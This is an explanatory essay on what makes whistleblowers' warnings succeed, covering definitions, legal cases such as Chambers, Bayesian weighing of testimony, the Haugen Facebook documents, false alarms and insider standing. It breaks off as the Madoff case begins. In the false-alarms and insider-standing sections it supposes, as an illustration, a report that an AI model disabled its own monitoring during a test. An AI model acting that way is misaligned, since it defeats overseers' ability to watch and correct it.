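# What makes a whistleblower's warning effective

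## What a warning is and what counts as its success

A whistleblower is a present or former member of an organisation who reports its wrongdoing or dangerous conduct to someone who may be able to act. The recipient can be a manager, a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public at large. A warning is a statement that a harm is coming and that somebody could still prevent or reduce it, whereas many reports concern things already done, such as a fraud in last year's accounts. Engineers have warned about reactors, a police chief about thinly staffed patrols, and employees of AI companies about the systems they help to build.

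Whether recipients act on a warning depends only partly on whether the danger is real. *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the American management researchers Near and Miceli, opens with a typical case. An employee tells the press that top managers refuse to correct flaws at their nuclear plant. The audience can attribute the complaint to resentment, dismiss the flaws as technicalities, or investigate. The example was based on real incidents, and each response had supporters among the American public.

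### The standard definition

The same paper supplied the definition that most later research starts from. Near and Miceli define whistleblowing as the disclosure, by a current or former member of an organisation, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices that the employer controls, "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review from 2021, still calls this definition widely used and accepted.

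The clause about the recipient is important. An employee who tells only her husband about the flaw has not blown the whistle. Near and Miceli add that the whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice herself. By definition, then, she informs someone who may be able to act when she cannot. But many recipients turn out to have no useful step they can take.

Scholars disagree about what counts as whistleblowing. Jubb, in *Whistleblowing* (1999), wanted to reserve the word for public accusations against an organisation. Dawson (2000), in a paper also titled *Whistleblowing*, replied that the purpose is to right a wrong, and that a complaint which does this inside the organisation counts just as much. Near and Miceli also include internal complaints. *Social Media as a Form of Virtual Whistleblowing* objects that the definition excludes customers, suppliers and outside auditors, who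 also see wrongdoing. That is true, but an outsider's warning raises a different question for the listener, who has to ask how the outsider could know.

The word "practices" is more awkward for warnings because it suggests something already under way. Dawson's own definition covers "actual, suspected or anticipated wrongdoing". The definition used by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, includes hazardous activities that threaten the public interest, according to *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, a 2026 review. Both definitions retain some version of the insider, and Transparency International's also retains the recipient who can act.

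### Observation and forecast

Someone who reports past wrongdoing is asking for punishment or repair, and any evidence for it already exists, whereas someone who warns of future harm is asking others to spend money or give up a plan now because of an event that has not happened. British law treats the two alike, since the *Employment Rights Act 1996* covers danger to anyone's health or safety that has occurred, is occurring or is likely to occur. American federal law covers future harm less readily, and one long case illustrates the difficulty.

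Teresa Chambers was chief of the United States Park Police. In late 2003, after the White House budget office decided against seeking more money for her force, she talked to a Washington Post reporter and a congressional staff member about the effects of the funding shortage. The Department of the Interior suspended her that December and dismissed her the following July. Federal law shields employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal workers' appeals, decided that she had merely disagreed with a budget decision.

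In *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008), appeal judges at the Federal Circuit held that the board had used the wrong test. They said that whether a danger is substantial and specific depends on how likely the harm is, how soon it may come, and how bad it would be. A warning about a danger that could do harm only under "speculative or improbable conditions" should not be protected, and a warning about harm in the distant future has a much weaker claim to protection than one about harm that may come soon. The judges drew on a 1978 Senate report, which would protect an engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission who says that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an official at the Environmental Protection Agency who complains that the agency does too little for the environment.

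In 2010 the same court ruled that one plain statement by Chambers was a protected disclosure. She had said that traffic accidents had increased on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where two officers were often on patrol instead of the recommended four. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the Merit Systems Protection Board then ordered the department to cancel her dismissal, seven years after her suspension.

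An observation won the case, meaning something that the messenger saw or can document. A forecast is what the messenger expects to happen. For example, it is an observation that two officers patrol a road meant for four, and anyone with the duty roster can check it. The claim that somebody will die as a result is a forecast, which also depends on beliefs about patrols, drivers and crashes. Most warnings contain both, with the observation as premise and the forecast as conclusion. A messenger can be right about the roster and wrong about the deaths, so it helps to assess the two separately before deciding how much to believe.

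Warnings about advanced AI rely heavily on forecasts, and lawmakers have begun to protect them. California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models signed in September 2025, protects some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if their employer has broken no law. This must be a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* raises the concern that this threshold will discourage people from speaking, because the risks are new and probabilistic and an employee can hardly calculate the harm exactly. The concern seems right, since the law requires forecasts to have a precision that usually only observations have.

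The same distinction helps to tell a whistleblower from a critic, or from someone who resigns in protest. Near and Miceli borrow the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for a dissatisfied member's options, voice (speaking up) and exit (leaving). Whistleblowing is voice. An employee who quits silently uses only exit, while one who quits and gives reasons uses both, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026. Whether such a resignation counts as whistleblowing depends on what the person discloses. *Blowing Whistles on Transnational Social Media* quotes a rival definition that requires the release of non-public information, which is a workable test. By that definition, a departing engineer who names a safety test the company skipped is a whistleblower, while one who only calls the company reckless is a critic. The critic may be right but gives the listener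 no new fact to check.

### Success as a chain

Chambers won her case, and that tells us nothing about whether the parkway got its officers. Vindication, publicity and legal protection are all things that a whistleblower may want, but a warning succeeds when the harm becomes smaller because somebody gave it. For that, four things have to happen. The recipient notices the warning, believes it and acts on it, and the action reduces the harm. If each step depends on the one before, the chance of success is a product:

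P(success) = P(notice) × P(belief, given notice) × P(action, given belief) × P(reduction, given action)

In an invented example of the first three links, a warning has a 0.8 chance of being noticed, a 0.3 chance of being believed once noticed, and a 0.2 chance of being acted on once believed. Its chance of leading to action is therefore 0.048, or about one in twenty. If the action then works half the time, the chance that the warning leads to action that works is 0.024.

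Now suppose that the whistleblower can improve one link. Doubling the chance of action from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the three-link product to 0.096, while making notice certain raises it only to 0.06. Making a link certain multiplies the product by 1/*p*, where *p* is the link's original probability, so the largest possible gain is a factor of 1.25 from notice, 3.3 from belief and 5 from action. Notice is often the easiest link to improve, through publicity, but in this example improving it can help the least.

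This arithmetic simplifies real cases in two ways. First, it ignores that strengthening one link can weaken another. If a lurid interview makes notice certain but cuts belief from 0.3 to 0.2, the product drops to 0.04, and the whistleblower would have done better to decline the interview. Second, it treats belief as all or nothing, when belief comes in degrees. A regulator who thinks a warning is probably wrong may still send an inspector, because an inspection is cheap.

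There is some evidence on where warnings fail, mostly from reports of corruption. In a 1997 Australian study of public-sector whistleblowers, summarised by Dawson, organisations followed correct procedure in only a third of cases, and in 26% the superior did nothing. Public employees surveyed by investigators in New South Wales expected warnings to fail at the point of action. Of these employees, 84% thought something could be done about corruption, but only 26% thought something would be.

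### The missing failures

To find out what makes warnings succeed, a researcher would want to compare successful warnings with failed ones. The failures are hard to find because they go missing at several points.

Some people who witness misconduct never report it. In *Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (2009), Vadera, Aguilera and Caza cite a survey in which 31% of American employees had witnessed misconduct by co-workers and only 52% of those had reported it. Who stays silent is unlikely to be random. Near and Miceli describe a survey of federal employees in which about 80% put effectiveness among their two most important motives for reporting, twice the share that chose protection from retaliation. If people who expect no result keep quiet, the reports that exist come from situations where people thought reporting could work.

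Other warnings reach a manager who ignores them, and they leave behind an email at most. Investigators may find that email after a disaster, but they won't look for an equally confident email about a disaster that never happened. The famous ignored warnings are therefore nearly all ones that proved right, and anyone who learns only from them will come to think that ignored insiders are usually correct.

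A successful warning can also be hard to recognize because it prevents the harm it predicted. Suppose an engineer's warning about the cooling system persuades the operator to replace it, and the reactor runs safely for thirty years. The reactor would have had the same history if the original system had been sound and the engineer mistaken, so the warning looks like a false alarm and the expense looks like waste. Testing the old pumps can sometimes confirm the warning if the engineer reported an existing defect, but not if the engineer only predicted a failure.

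Random surveys partly address this by including observers who stayed silent as well as those who spoke. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 randomly selected employees of 15 organisations. Observers were more likely to report when they had convincing evidence and the wrongdoing was serious. These findings explain who speaks, but not who gets a hearing. When Vadera and colleagues sorted the literature in 2009, they found work on who observes wrongdoing, who reports it, how the process runs and who suffers retaliation. They had no heading for whether the harm stopped, although Near and Miceli did study effectiveness in later work.

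*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to learn from cases. Beri and Baker wanted to advise governments on how to set up an office to receive tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, using interviews, press reports and academic sources to fill in 58 fields. Where the sources lacked an answer, they gave a range by counting the unknown cases first as all "no" and then as all "yes".

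| What Beri and Baker recorded | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| The whistleblower was an insider | at least 90% |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| The first tip went outside the organisation | 50% |
| The last tip went outside the organisation | at least 83% |

Beri and Baker acknowledge that they sampled only successful, famous tips. Just four of the thirty whistleblowers were anonymous, which they think is probably an artefact of this sampling, since a story with a named hero spreads more widely. The sample is also small enough that the true share, even among famous cases, could be anywhere from about 4% to 31%. In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was ongoing, and the most common kind was fraud, so the sample is better evidence about reports of present misconduct than about forecasts.

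The most serious limitation is that the sample has no unsuccessful whistleblowers for comparison. At least 90% of the successful ones were insiders, but if the same share of unsuccessful ones were too, being an insider made no difference to success. The sample cannot rule that out. Retaliation was also common among those who succeeded, so it does not always defeat a warning, but the sample cannot show how often it does.

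The move from internal to external recipients is the easiest figure to over-read, because it doesn't necessarily mean that outsiders are better at acting. People mostly go outside after an internal complaint has failed, as Dawson notes, and an internal complaint that works seldom makes anyone famous. An employee whose manager fixed the problem the same week would not be on either list. Beri and Baker partly addressed this by comparing the first and last steps within each case, which includes early attempts that failed, but only those of people who later succeeded.

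Better data exist in files that outsiders cannot read. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, a financial regulator, received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. This is fewer than one award for every 500 tips, although investigations take years and most awards are for older tips. The tips that earned no award include accurate warnings that led to no action, mixed in with mistaken ones, and the agency protects the identities of the people who sent them.

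## Credibility: how far a warning should move a listener

Credibility is how knowledgeable and honest an audience believes a messenger to be. A false warning can come from someone who is mistaken or someone who is lying, so a listener has to consider both possibilities. Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2016) therefore represented expertise and trustworthiness separately in their probabilistic model of arguments that rest on an expert's word.

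People who give warnings often have sincerity without knowledge, or knowledge without clear sincerity. A night guard who reports a strange smell at a chemical plant may be entirely sincere and know no chemistry. The engineer who designed the tanks knows them best, but he is also defending his own work when he calls them safe. Evidence of sincerity is weak evidence of knowledge, and the reverse is also true. A whistleblower who gives up a fortune to speak looks more honest, but the sacrifice doesn't make her better informed.

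Credibility is a perception, so an audience can give a messenger too much or too little of it. Psychologists have measured how much a source's reputation influences people, while probability theory addresses how much it should.

### How much the source moves people

*The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports a classic experiment in which Yale students read booklets of four short articles on current disputed topics. The students read identical articles credited to different sources. For example, some read an article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine under the name of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom about 94% of the students had rated trustworthy. Others read it under the name of the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which about 1% had rated trustworthy.

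The articles shifted opinion toward their position in a net 23.0% of cases when they carried a trusted name, compared with 6.6% when they carried a distrusted one. The gap varied a lot by topic. It was 36% against zero for submarines, but on the future of movie theaters a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine. Both groups learned the facts about equally well, answering 84% and 81.5% of quiz questions correctly. Students who distrusted a source such as Pravda still took in what the article said, but were less likely to accept it.

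Four weeks later the difference in opinion had vanished. The trusted sources' effect had fallen by 10.7 percentage points, to about 12%, and the distrusted sources' effect had risen by 7.4, to about 14%. Hovland and Weiss thought that the students still remembered the arguments but no longer spontaneously connected them with the source. Psychologists call this delayed gain by a distrusted message the sleeper effect.

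Only 61 students attended all three sessions of the experiment, and later work supports the fading of credible messages better than the strengthening of distrusted ones. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, pooled 72 sets of data. Messages from credible sources lost force over time, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Messages that came with a reason for distrust gained only 0.08, and the opinions of people who had read no message rose by the same amount. A real sleeper effect, of about 0.25, appeared only when readers had the knowledge or motivation to think about the message and learned of the reason for distrust after reading it.

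Those conditions are narrow, but they resemble what happens to many whistleblowers. Interested readers take in the disclosure first, and the employer's attack on the whistleblower's character comes a day or two later. If the laboratory result holds outside the laboratory, such an attack does most of its damage early. It may not hold for a famous whistleblower, though. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect where people can't think of a position without thinking of the person who holds it, and reporters name a well-known whistleblower every time they return to the story.

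The source matters less than the attention it gets would suggest. Wilson and Sherrell (1993), in *Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, calculated that differences between sources explained 9% of the variance in persuasion on average, and differences in expertise 16%. These correspond to correlations of roughly 0.3 and 0.4. The figures are probably too high, because they come only from studies that reported significant effects. Much of the rest depends on the argument and on what the listener already believed. In the Yale experiment, students judged an article's conclusion justified in 72% of cases when they already agreed with it and saw a trusted name on it, and in 37% when neither was true.

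A respected insider with thin evidence might have more influence than the evidence warrants. *How People Can Become Persuaded by Weak Messages Presented by Credible Communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) describes a sleeper effect in which a weak message from a credible source becomes more persuasive over time.

### How much it should move them

Suppose that a listener thinks a danger 2% likely, which makes the odds 1 to 49. An engineer then warns of it. The listener needs two estimates: how often an engineer in this position would give such a warning if the danger were real, and how often if it were not. If the answers are 30% and 3%, the warning is ten times as probable when the danger is real, so its likelihood ratio is 10. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, then gives:

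new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

| Evidence | Odds of danger | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One witness with a ratio of 10 | 10 to 49 | 17% |
| The same, plus an independent witness with a ratio of 10 | 100 to 49 | 67% |
| The same, plus a witness who mostly repeats the first (ratio 1.5) | 15 to 49 | 23% |

One good witness raises the probability more than eightfold, but the danger is still probably not real. A listener who started at 20% would reach 71% on the same testimony, so two people can agree completely about how reliable the engineer is and still disagree about whether to believe her. Many arguments over a whistleblower's character probably come from such differences in starting belief. People who already feared AI and people who did not will come away from the same resignation letter with different beliefs, even if both groups treat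 its writer fairly.

The likelihood ratio also shows how knowledge and honesty combine. Suppose an honest engineer would give the warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 9% of the time if it is not, which again makes a ratio of 10. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the engineer is insincere, perhaps because of a grudge, and would give the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger is real. The probability of a warning is still 90% if the danger is real, but if it is not, the probability rises from 9% to 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 90%, or about 25%. The ratio falls to 3.6, and the listener should raise their estimate of the danger from 2% to only about 7%.

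More expertise can't make up for possible insincerity. Even if the engineer never made an honest mistake, she might still give false warnings insincerely, so the ratio could not rise above 5. The night guard who would be equally alarmed by a leak and by a new floor cleaner has a ratio of 1 however sincere he is, so his alarm should not change how likely the listener thinks a leak is. An audience that argues only about a whistleblower's sincerity, or only about her qualifications, can therefore miss the main reason to doubt her warning.

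### Whether a second witness adds anything

In the table, a second witness raises the probability to either 67% or 23%, depending only on how he came to believe in the danger. The weight of his warning depends on how much more probable it is if the danger is real than if it is not, given that the first witness has already spoken. Someone who mostly repeats what he heard might join in 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it is not, which gives the ratio of 1.5.

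People are not very good at noticing when reports that agree all rely on one source. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes four experiments in which several agreeing reports drew either on independent sources or on a single one. Participants were equally confident in both cases, even right after saying that independent sources were more believable.

People get somewhat better at discounting repetition as they see more of it. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, showed people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. One group saw a new expert quoted in each post, while the other saw the same expert quoted repeatedly by different news outlets. After the first three supporting posts, confidence had risen in both groups. Over the next six, it kept rising for those who saw new experts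 and levelled off for those who saw the same one. The same pattern appeared in another experiment, where the posts opposed the crops. But a whistleblower's story may reach most of its audience only three or four times, which may be too few for them to start discounting the repetition.

Warnings from several colleagues are hard to weigh because they come from separate people with much the same information. Suppose twenty engineers at an AI company sign a letter saying that a model is unsafe, and all of them rely on one internal test. If the test gives a bad result 90% of the time for an unsafe model and 9% of the time for a safe one, a bad result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 10, and the whole letter can't raise them any further. A listener who started at 2% would move to 17%, however many engineers signed. Three engineers who had each gotten a bad result from unrelated tests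 of the same quality would move her to 95%.

The other nineteen signatures still make it much less likely that somebody invented the test or misreported the result. In the earlier example, doubt about the engineer's sincerity cut the ratio from 10 to 3.6. Colleagues who confirm what she saw can restore most of the difference, because they give listeners more reason to trust her honesty, though not her knowledge. The same applies to the colleagues who confirmed Jacob Coxon's account after he left Anthropic.

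A shared culture creates the same problem less visibly. People who join a company because they already believe that AI could be catastrophic tend to read an ambiguous result as a bad sign. They share forecasts and find the same arguments persuasive. Their warnings would be fairly common even if the danger were small, so each one is weaker evidence. Each further warning adds even less, so fifty from this group provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones. A warning should count for more if it comes from an engineer who expected the system to be safe and whose team still does. Dismissing the first group would still be a mistake, because people who worry about a danger are also the most likely to look for it.

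Some organisations now try to create independence between accounts. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* describes Psst.org, a non-profit that lets employees deposit what they know in an encrypted safe and matches them with colleagues who have deposited something similar. If two employees write down their accounts before either knows of the other, neither can be repeating the other's report, though both may be relying on the same meeting or memo.

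### What documents change

Listeners can skip much of this reasoning when a whistleblower hands over an internal memo. They can read it themselves, so they need to know only that it is real, not whether she is honest about what it contains. Whoever wrote the memo was usually writing for colleagues rather than the public, and would seldom have had a reason to exaggerate the company's failings. A damaging memo is therefore better evidence than the same statement from someone who has left in anger.

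Leaked documents still leave three doubts. They may be forged, and the investigative editor Sandrine Rigaud told GIJN that AI systems now make hacked or supposedly hacked material easier to fake convincingly. A source who helps reporters check the documents is therefore valuable. Mark MacGann, who gave The Guardian more than 100,000 records from Uber, gave reporters this help, but Rigaud called him an exception. The documents may also be a biased selection, since the leaker chose them and the public can't see what she left out. Finally, readers may misunderstand them, because employees write for people who know the background.

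Documents also help more with observations than with forecasts. A memo can show that a test failed or that a manager knew about it. It can show that the company's own researchers expected a disaster, but their forecast could still be wrong.

### Frances Haugen and the Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a computer scientist, was a product manager at Facebook from 2019 to 2021. Before leaving, she photographed about 20,000 pages of internal documents and passed material to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. In September 2021 the newspaper began publishing the "Facebook Files", a series of nine articles based on the documents, according to Jahn (2026) in *Meta will complain for as long as it can*.

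Much of the material was Facebook's own research. On a 2019 slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Another presentation reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Other documents described "cross-check", a programme that shielded politicians, celebrities and other prominent users from normal rule enforcement. Staff had also warned that a 2018 change to the news feed, meant to encourage conversation between friends, was rewarding angry and divisive posts.

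The Facebook documents that Haugen leaked had effects before the public knew she was the source. On September 27, 2021, Facebook suspended its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13, and Haugen revealed her name on television on October 3. The leak was not the only cause, since the plan already had powerful opponents, including 44 attorneys general who had written against it in May. But only the few people who knew Haugen was the source could have relied on her reputation.

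Facebook attacked both Frances Haugen and the interpretation of the documents she had leaked. After she testified to a Senate subcommittee on October 5, the company pointed out that she had worked there for less than two years, had managed nobody, had never attended a decision meeting with top executives and had said repeatedly that she did not work on the subjects in question. If the case had rested on her word, these points would have been a serious reason to doubt that she knew enough to be credible, but they had little bearing on slides that she had not written.

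The dispute about the research was more substantial. Facebook's head of research replied that the "one in three" referred only to girls who had already reported problems with body image, and that some of the work drew on as few as 40 teenagers. The company also said that on 11 of 12 issues, such as loneliness and sadness, more of the girls who struggled with them said Instagram helped than said it hurt, with body image the exception. The company was right that the figure covered only those girls and that asking teenagers what makes them feel worse can't establish what does, but its own researchers had written the headline on the slide.

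Both sides could therefore be partly right, because the documents were strong evidence of what the company's staff had found and told their managers, but much weaker evidence of how much harm Instagram caused. They gave even weaker support for Haugen's remedies. She urged platforms to show posts in chronological order instead of ranking them by predicted engagement, but divisive posts had spread widely on Twitter and Instagram when both used chronological feeds.

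What the company knew mattered a great deal in court, since much of the litigation concerned whether it had misled the public. In March 2026, almost five years after Haugen's disclosures, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, Facebook's parent company, to pay $375 million in penalties for endangering children, and a Los Angeles verdict against the company followed the next morning (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for designing addictive platforms that had harmed a young woman's mental health. Haugen told WGLT (2026), an American public radio station, that the two rulings could signal a larger trend.

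According to News From The States (2026), in *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B*, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. The states had accused it of hiding findings that its apps were addictive. Under the terms listed by Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections*, Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day, block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. and hide "likes" from them. It must also offer young users a feed without algorithmic personalisation, which is close to what Haugen had asked for. She called the settlement a great jumping-off point for regulation, according to Hughes (2026), in *After Meta's US settlement, whistleblower more optimistic about child safety*.

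Another New Mexico jury decided in September 2026 that 26 of 29 public statements by Facebook and its executives were wilfully deceptive. Nine of these concerned Cambridge Analytica, a data scandal that came to light before Haugen joined the company. But *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that the state's lawyer also questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about cross-check.

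It is hard to say how much of this Haugen caused. According to the website TechDefused, jurors in the March trials saw executives' emails and staff studies, including one the company later halted, which suggested that using Facebook less reduced depression and anxiety. Lawyers can force a company to hand over such material without a leak, although a leak helps them know what to look for. The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in 2022, and Britain adopted its Online Safety Act in 2023. Drafts of both existed before Haugen spoke, so at most she strengthened them. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025.

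The case seems to have made later disclosures harder inside the industry. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst.org, told GIJN that technology companies had learned from Haugen to lock down their information and watch their employees more closely. She sees more people who hold only a small piece of the evidence. Cayce Savage, a former Meta researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that the company had changed "for the worse" since Haugen's disclosure, as Feiner reported for The Verge. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both March trials, said that the company's research teams seemed to have less freedom than before. Critics of a company have an interest in saying such things, but a company does have a clear incentive to avoid studying the harm it does, because the research creates documents that a future whistleblower could leak.

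### False alarms

Haugen's documents described harms that researchers could already measure. Someone who warns of a future catastrophe faces an additional problem when time passes and it hasn't happened. Officials who issue warnings have long worried that the public will stop listening, as the villagers do in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

The best evidence comes from weather warnings, because there are thousands of them and the outcome is soon known. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher, with other conditions held constant.

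Other researchers have found that false alarms have much less effect. Dow and Cutter (1998), in *Crying Wolf*, studied coastal residents of South Carolina who were told to evacuate for two hurricanes in the summer of 1996 that both came ashore in North Carolina instead. The first false alarm had little influence on people's decisions about the second hurricane. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. Residents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, and a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter.

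These results conflict less than they seem to. Surveys record what people say they do, while casualty figures record what happened, so the latter deserve more weight on whether false alarms lead to deaths. But counties differ in many ways that a statistical model can miss. The results suggest that false alarms probably do some damage, but that people forgive a great many of them when they understand the hazard and the precaution takes little effort. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants decided whether to salt icy roads on the advice of a computer program. Telling them the probability of frost made a significant difference to whether they followed the advice, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not.

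Warnings about AI are much rarer than tornado warnings, and most don't give a date by which the harm should have happened, but some can be checked. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It released the model that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. A listener can reasonably count that as a false alarm about one model and trust the next such announcement slightly less. But how much a year without disaster should count against a warning of a larger catastrophe depends on what the warning predicted.

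Suppose the witness who brought the listener's belief to 17% had said that the catastrophe had a 2% chance of happening in any given year. In that case, 98% of years will be quiet if she is right, and all of them will be if there is no danger. A quiet year therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 and lowers the listener's belief from 16.9% to 16.7%. Ten quiet years lower it to about 14%. If the witness had instead given even odds of catastrophe within twelve months, a single quiet year would lower it to 9%. A critic is therefore wrong to treat a quiet year as equally strong evidence against a low-probability warning and a confident one with a deadline.

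The messenger's record is separate from the danger. Someone who has warned every year for a decade would probably have warned this year whatever had happened in the laboratory, so the latest warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and the listener learns almost nothing from it. She has no reason to think the danger is smaller than before, but she should save her attention for someone who doesn't usually speak. A year without incident is mostly evidence about the systems people used that year, and only weak evidence about stronger ones that companies have yet to build.

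Critics can fairly object that this reasoning protects almost any forecast from refutation. At 2% a year, it would take about 34 quiet years to halve the odds that the whistleblower was right, and no regulator can wait that long to find out whom to believe. Listeners have to test the warning in other ways, above all by checking the observations behind it. If the whistleblower says that a model disabled its own monitoring during a test last March, they can check whether the company has a record of it.

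## Insider standing: what being inside adds and what it does not

A listener who wants to know whether a model really disabled its own monitoring during a test last March needs somebody who was there or who can find the record, and usually only an insider qualifies. Nearly all of the famous whistleblowers in Beri and Baker were insiders, but that alone can't show how much being inside helped. Dividing insider standing into access, expertise and power makes this easier to judge.

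Access is the ability to see facts that outsiders can't, such as test results or meeting minutes. Expertise is the ability to work out what those facts mean. Power is the ability to make the organisation respond, through formal authority or because the organisation would struggle without the person.

People often have access to information, the expertise to understand it, or the power to act on it without having all three. A contractor who cleans a laboratory may overhear that a safety test has failed without knowing what the test measures. A university professor may understand the test better than anyone at the company but never see the result. A finance director could stop the project but might have neither seen the result nor understood it. Frances Haugen had access to a great deal of research that she had not done herself, and she had little power at Facebook. Teresa Chambers ran a police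 force and knew its work well, but other people set its budget.

An insider's access makes her observations believable, and her expertise supports the conclusions she draws from them. Her power mostly affects whether anyone acts, since a manager may give way to an engineer he can't replace even if he thinks she is wrong.

An insider's silence can also be evidence that there is no danger. The engineer from the earlier example would warn 30% of the time if a danger were real and 3% of the time if it were not. Her silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 70/97, or about 0.72, and a listener who thought the danger 2% likely should lower that to about 1.5%. The silence of someone who could not have seen the danger is no evidence either way. If fear of dismissal made the engineer ten times less likely to speak in either case, her warning would still have a ratio of 10, but her silence would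 have a ratio of about 0.97 and be almost worthless as evidence. A company that frightens its employees therefore can't cite their silence as evidence that its products are safe.

### What researchers have measured

Near and Miceli returned to the subject in *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), ten years after their first paper. Nearly 40 state legislatures had passed laws to protect whistleblowers by then, but Near and Miceli called research on what makes whistleblowers effective "woefully absent". They thought it wrong to encourage people to blow the whistle without knowing what makes it likely to work.

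"Effective Whistle-Blowing" (Near and Miceli, 1995) counts a whistleblower as effective if the wrongdoing stops within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report. Its model sorts the influences on effectiveness into five groups: the characteristics of the whistleblower, the recipient of the report, the wrongdoer, the wrongdoing and the organisation. A whistleblower should do better if she is credible and powerful, and worse if the wrongdoer is. An organisation that depends on the wrongdoing, perhaps for much of its revenue, should be slower to stop it. Insider standing enters the model mainly as the whistleblower's power relative to that of the person she accuses.

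Miceli and Near tested parts of the model in three field studies, reported in *What Makes Whistle-Blowers Effective?* (2002). A serious weakness of the studies is that they relied on whistleblowers' own perceptions of whether the wrongdoing had stopped. An employee who has left the company, or whose colleagues no longer talk to her, may not know what happened after her report. If she gave up a promotion to make the report, she has a motive to believe it achieved something, while a bitter employee may overlook a real improvement.

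Another problem arises when the same person reports both the cause and the effect. Suppose that confident people tend to describe themselves as influential and to think that their complaints worked. A questionnaire would then link influence to effectiveness even if influence made no difference. To rule this out, researchers would need a separate record of the outcome, such as an inspection report. The same two scholars later wrote *Whistle-blowing in organizations* (2008) with Terry Dworkin, and subtitled its chapter on effectiveness "we have a lot to learn".

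Court and government records avoid the problem of self-report. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) matched employees' allegations, obtained from the US government, with all enforcement actions for misleading financial statements. When whistleblowers were involved, companies and employees received larger fines, prison sentences were longer, and regulators began proceedings sooner.

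An earlier version of the paper found that penalties were 30% higher with a whistleblower and prison sentences nearly twice as long, according to Compliance Week, a trade publication. JD Supra, a legal news service, reported that 145 of the actions involved at least one whistleblower and that the extra penalties came to more than $16 billion. That is about $110 million per case, although a few enormous cases could account for most of it. The whole process took ten months longer on average, which is compatible with an earlier start. It probably took longer because whistleblowers gave investigators more to look into.

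These figures don't show that the whistleblowers caused the larger penalties. A bigger fraud probably has more witnesses, which makes a whistleblower more likely, and it is also more likely to end in a heavy fine. Call and colleagues controlled for the number and type of violations and, as the finance magazine CFO reported, for the company's size, debt, industry and enforcement history. But frauds that match on all of these can still differ in how brazen they were.

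The more important limit for the question of standing is that the study compares cases with employee allegations to cases without them, rather than insiders' tips to equally detailed tips from outsiders. It also covers only cases in which the government took action, so it leaves out the accurate tips that regulators set aside, including one about the largest Ponzi scheme in history.

### Harry Markopolos and the Madoff fraud

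Bernard Madoff was a respected New York stockbroker who also managed money for wealthy people, charities and pension funds. In December 2008 he confessed that this part of his business was a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator pays existing investors with money from new ones. Customers had lost about $50 billion, by estimates at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had received complaints about him for 16 years.

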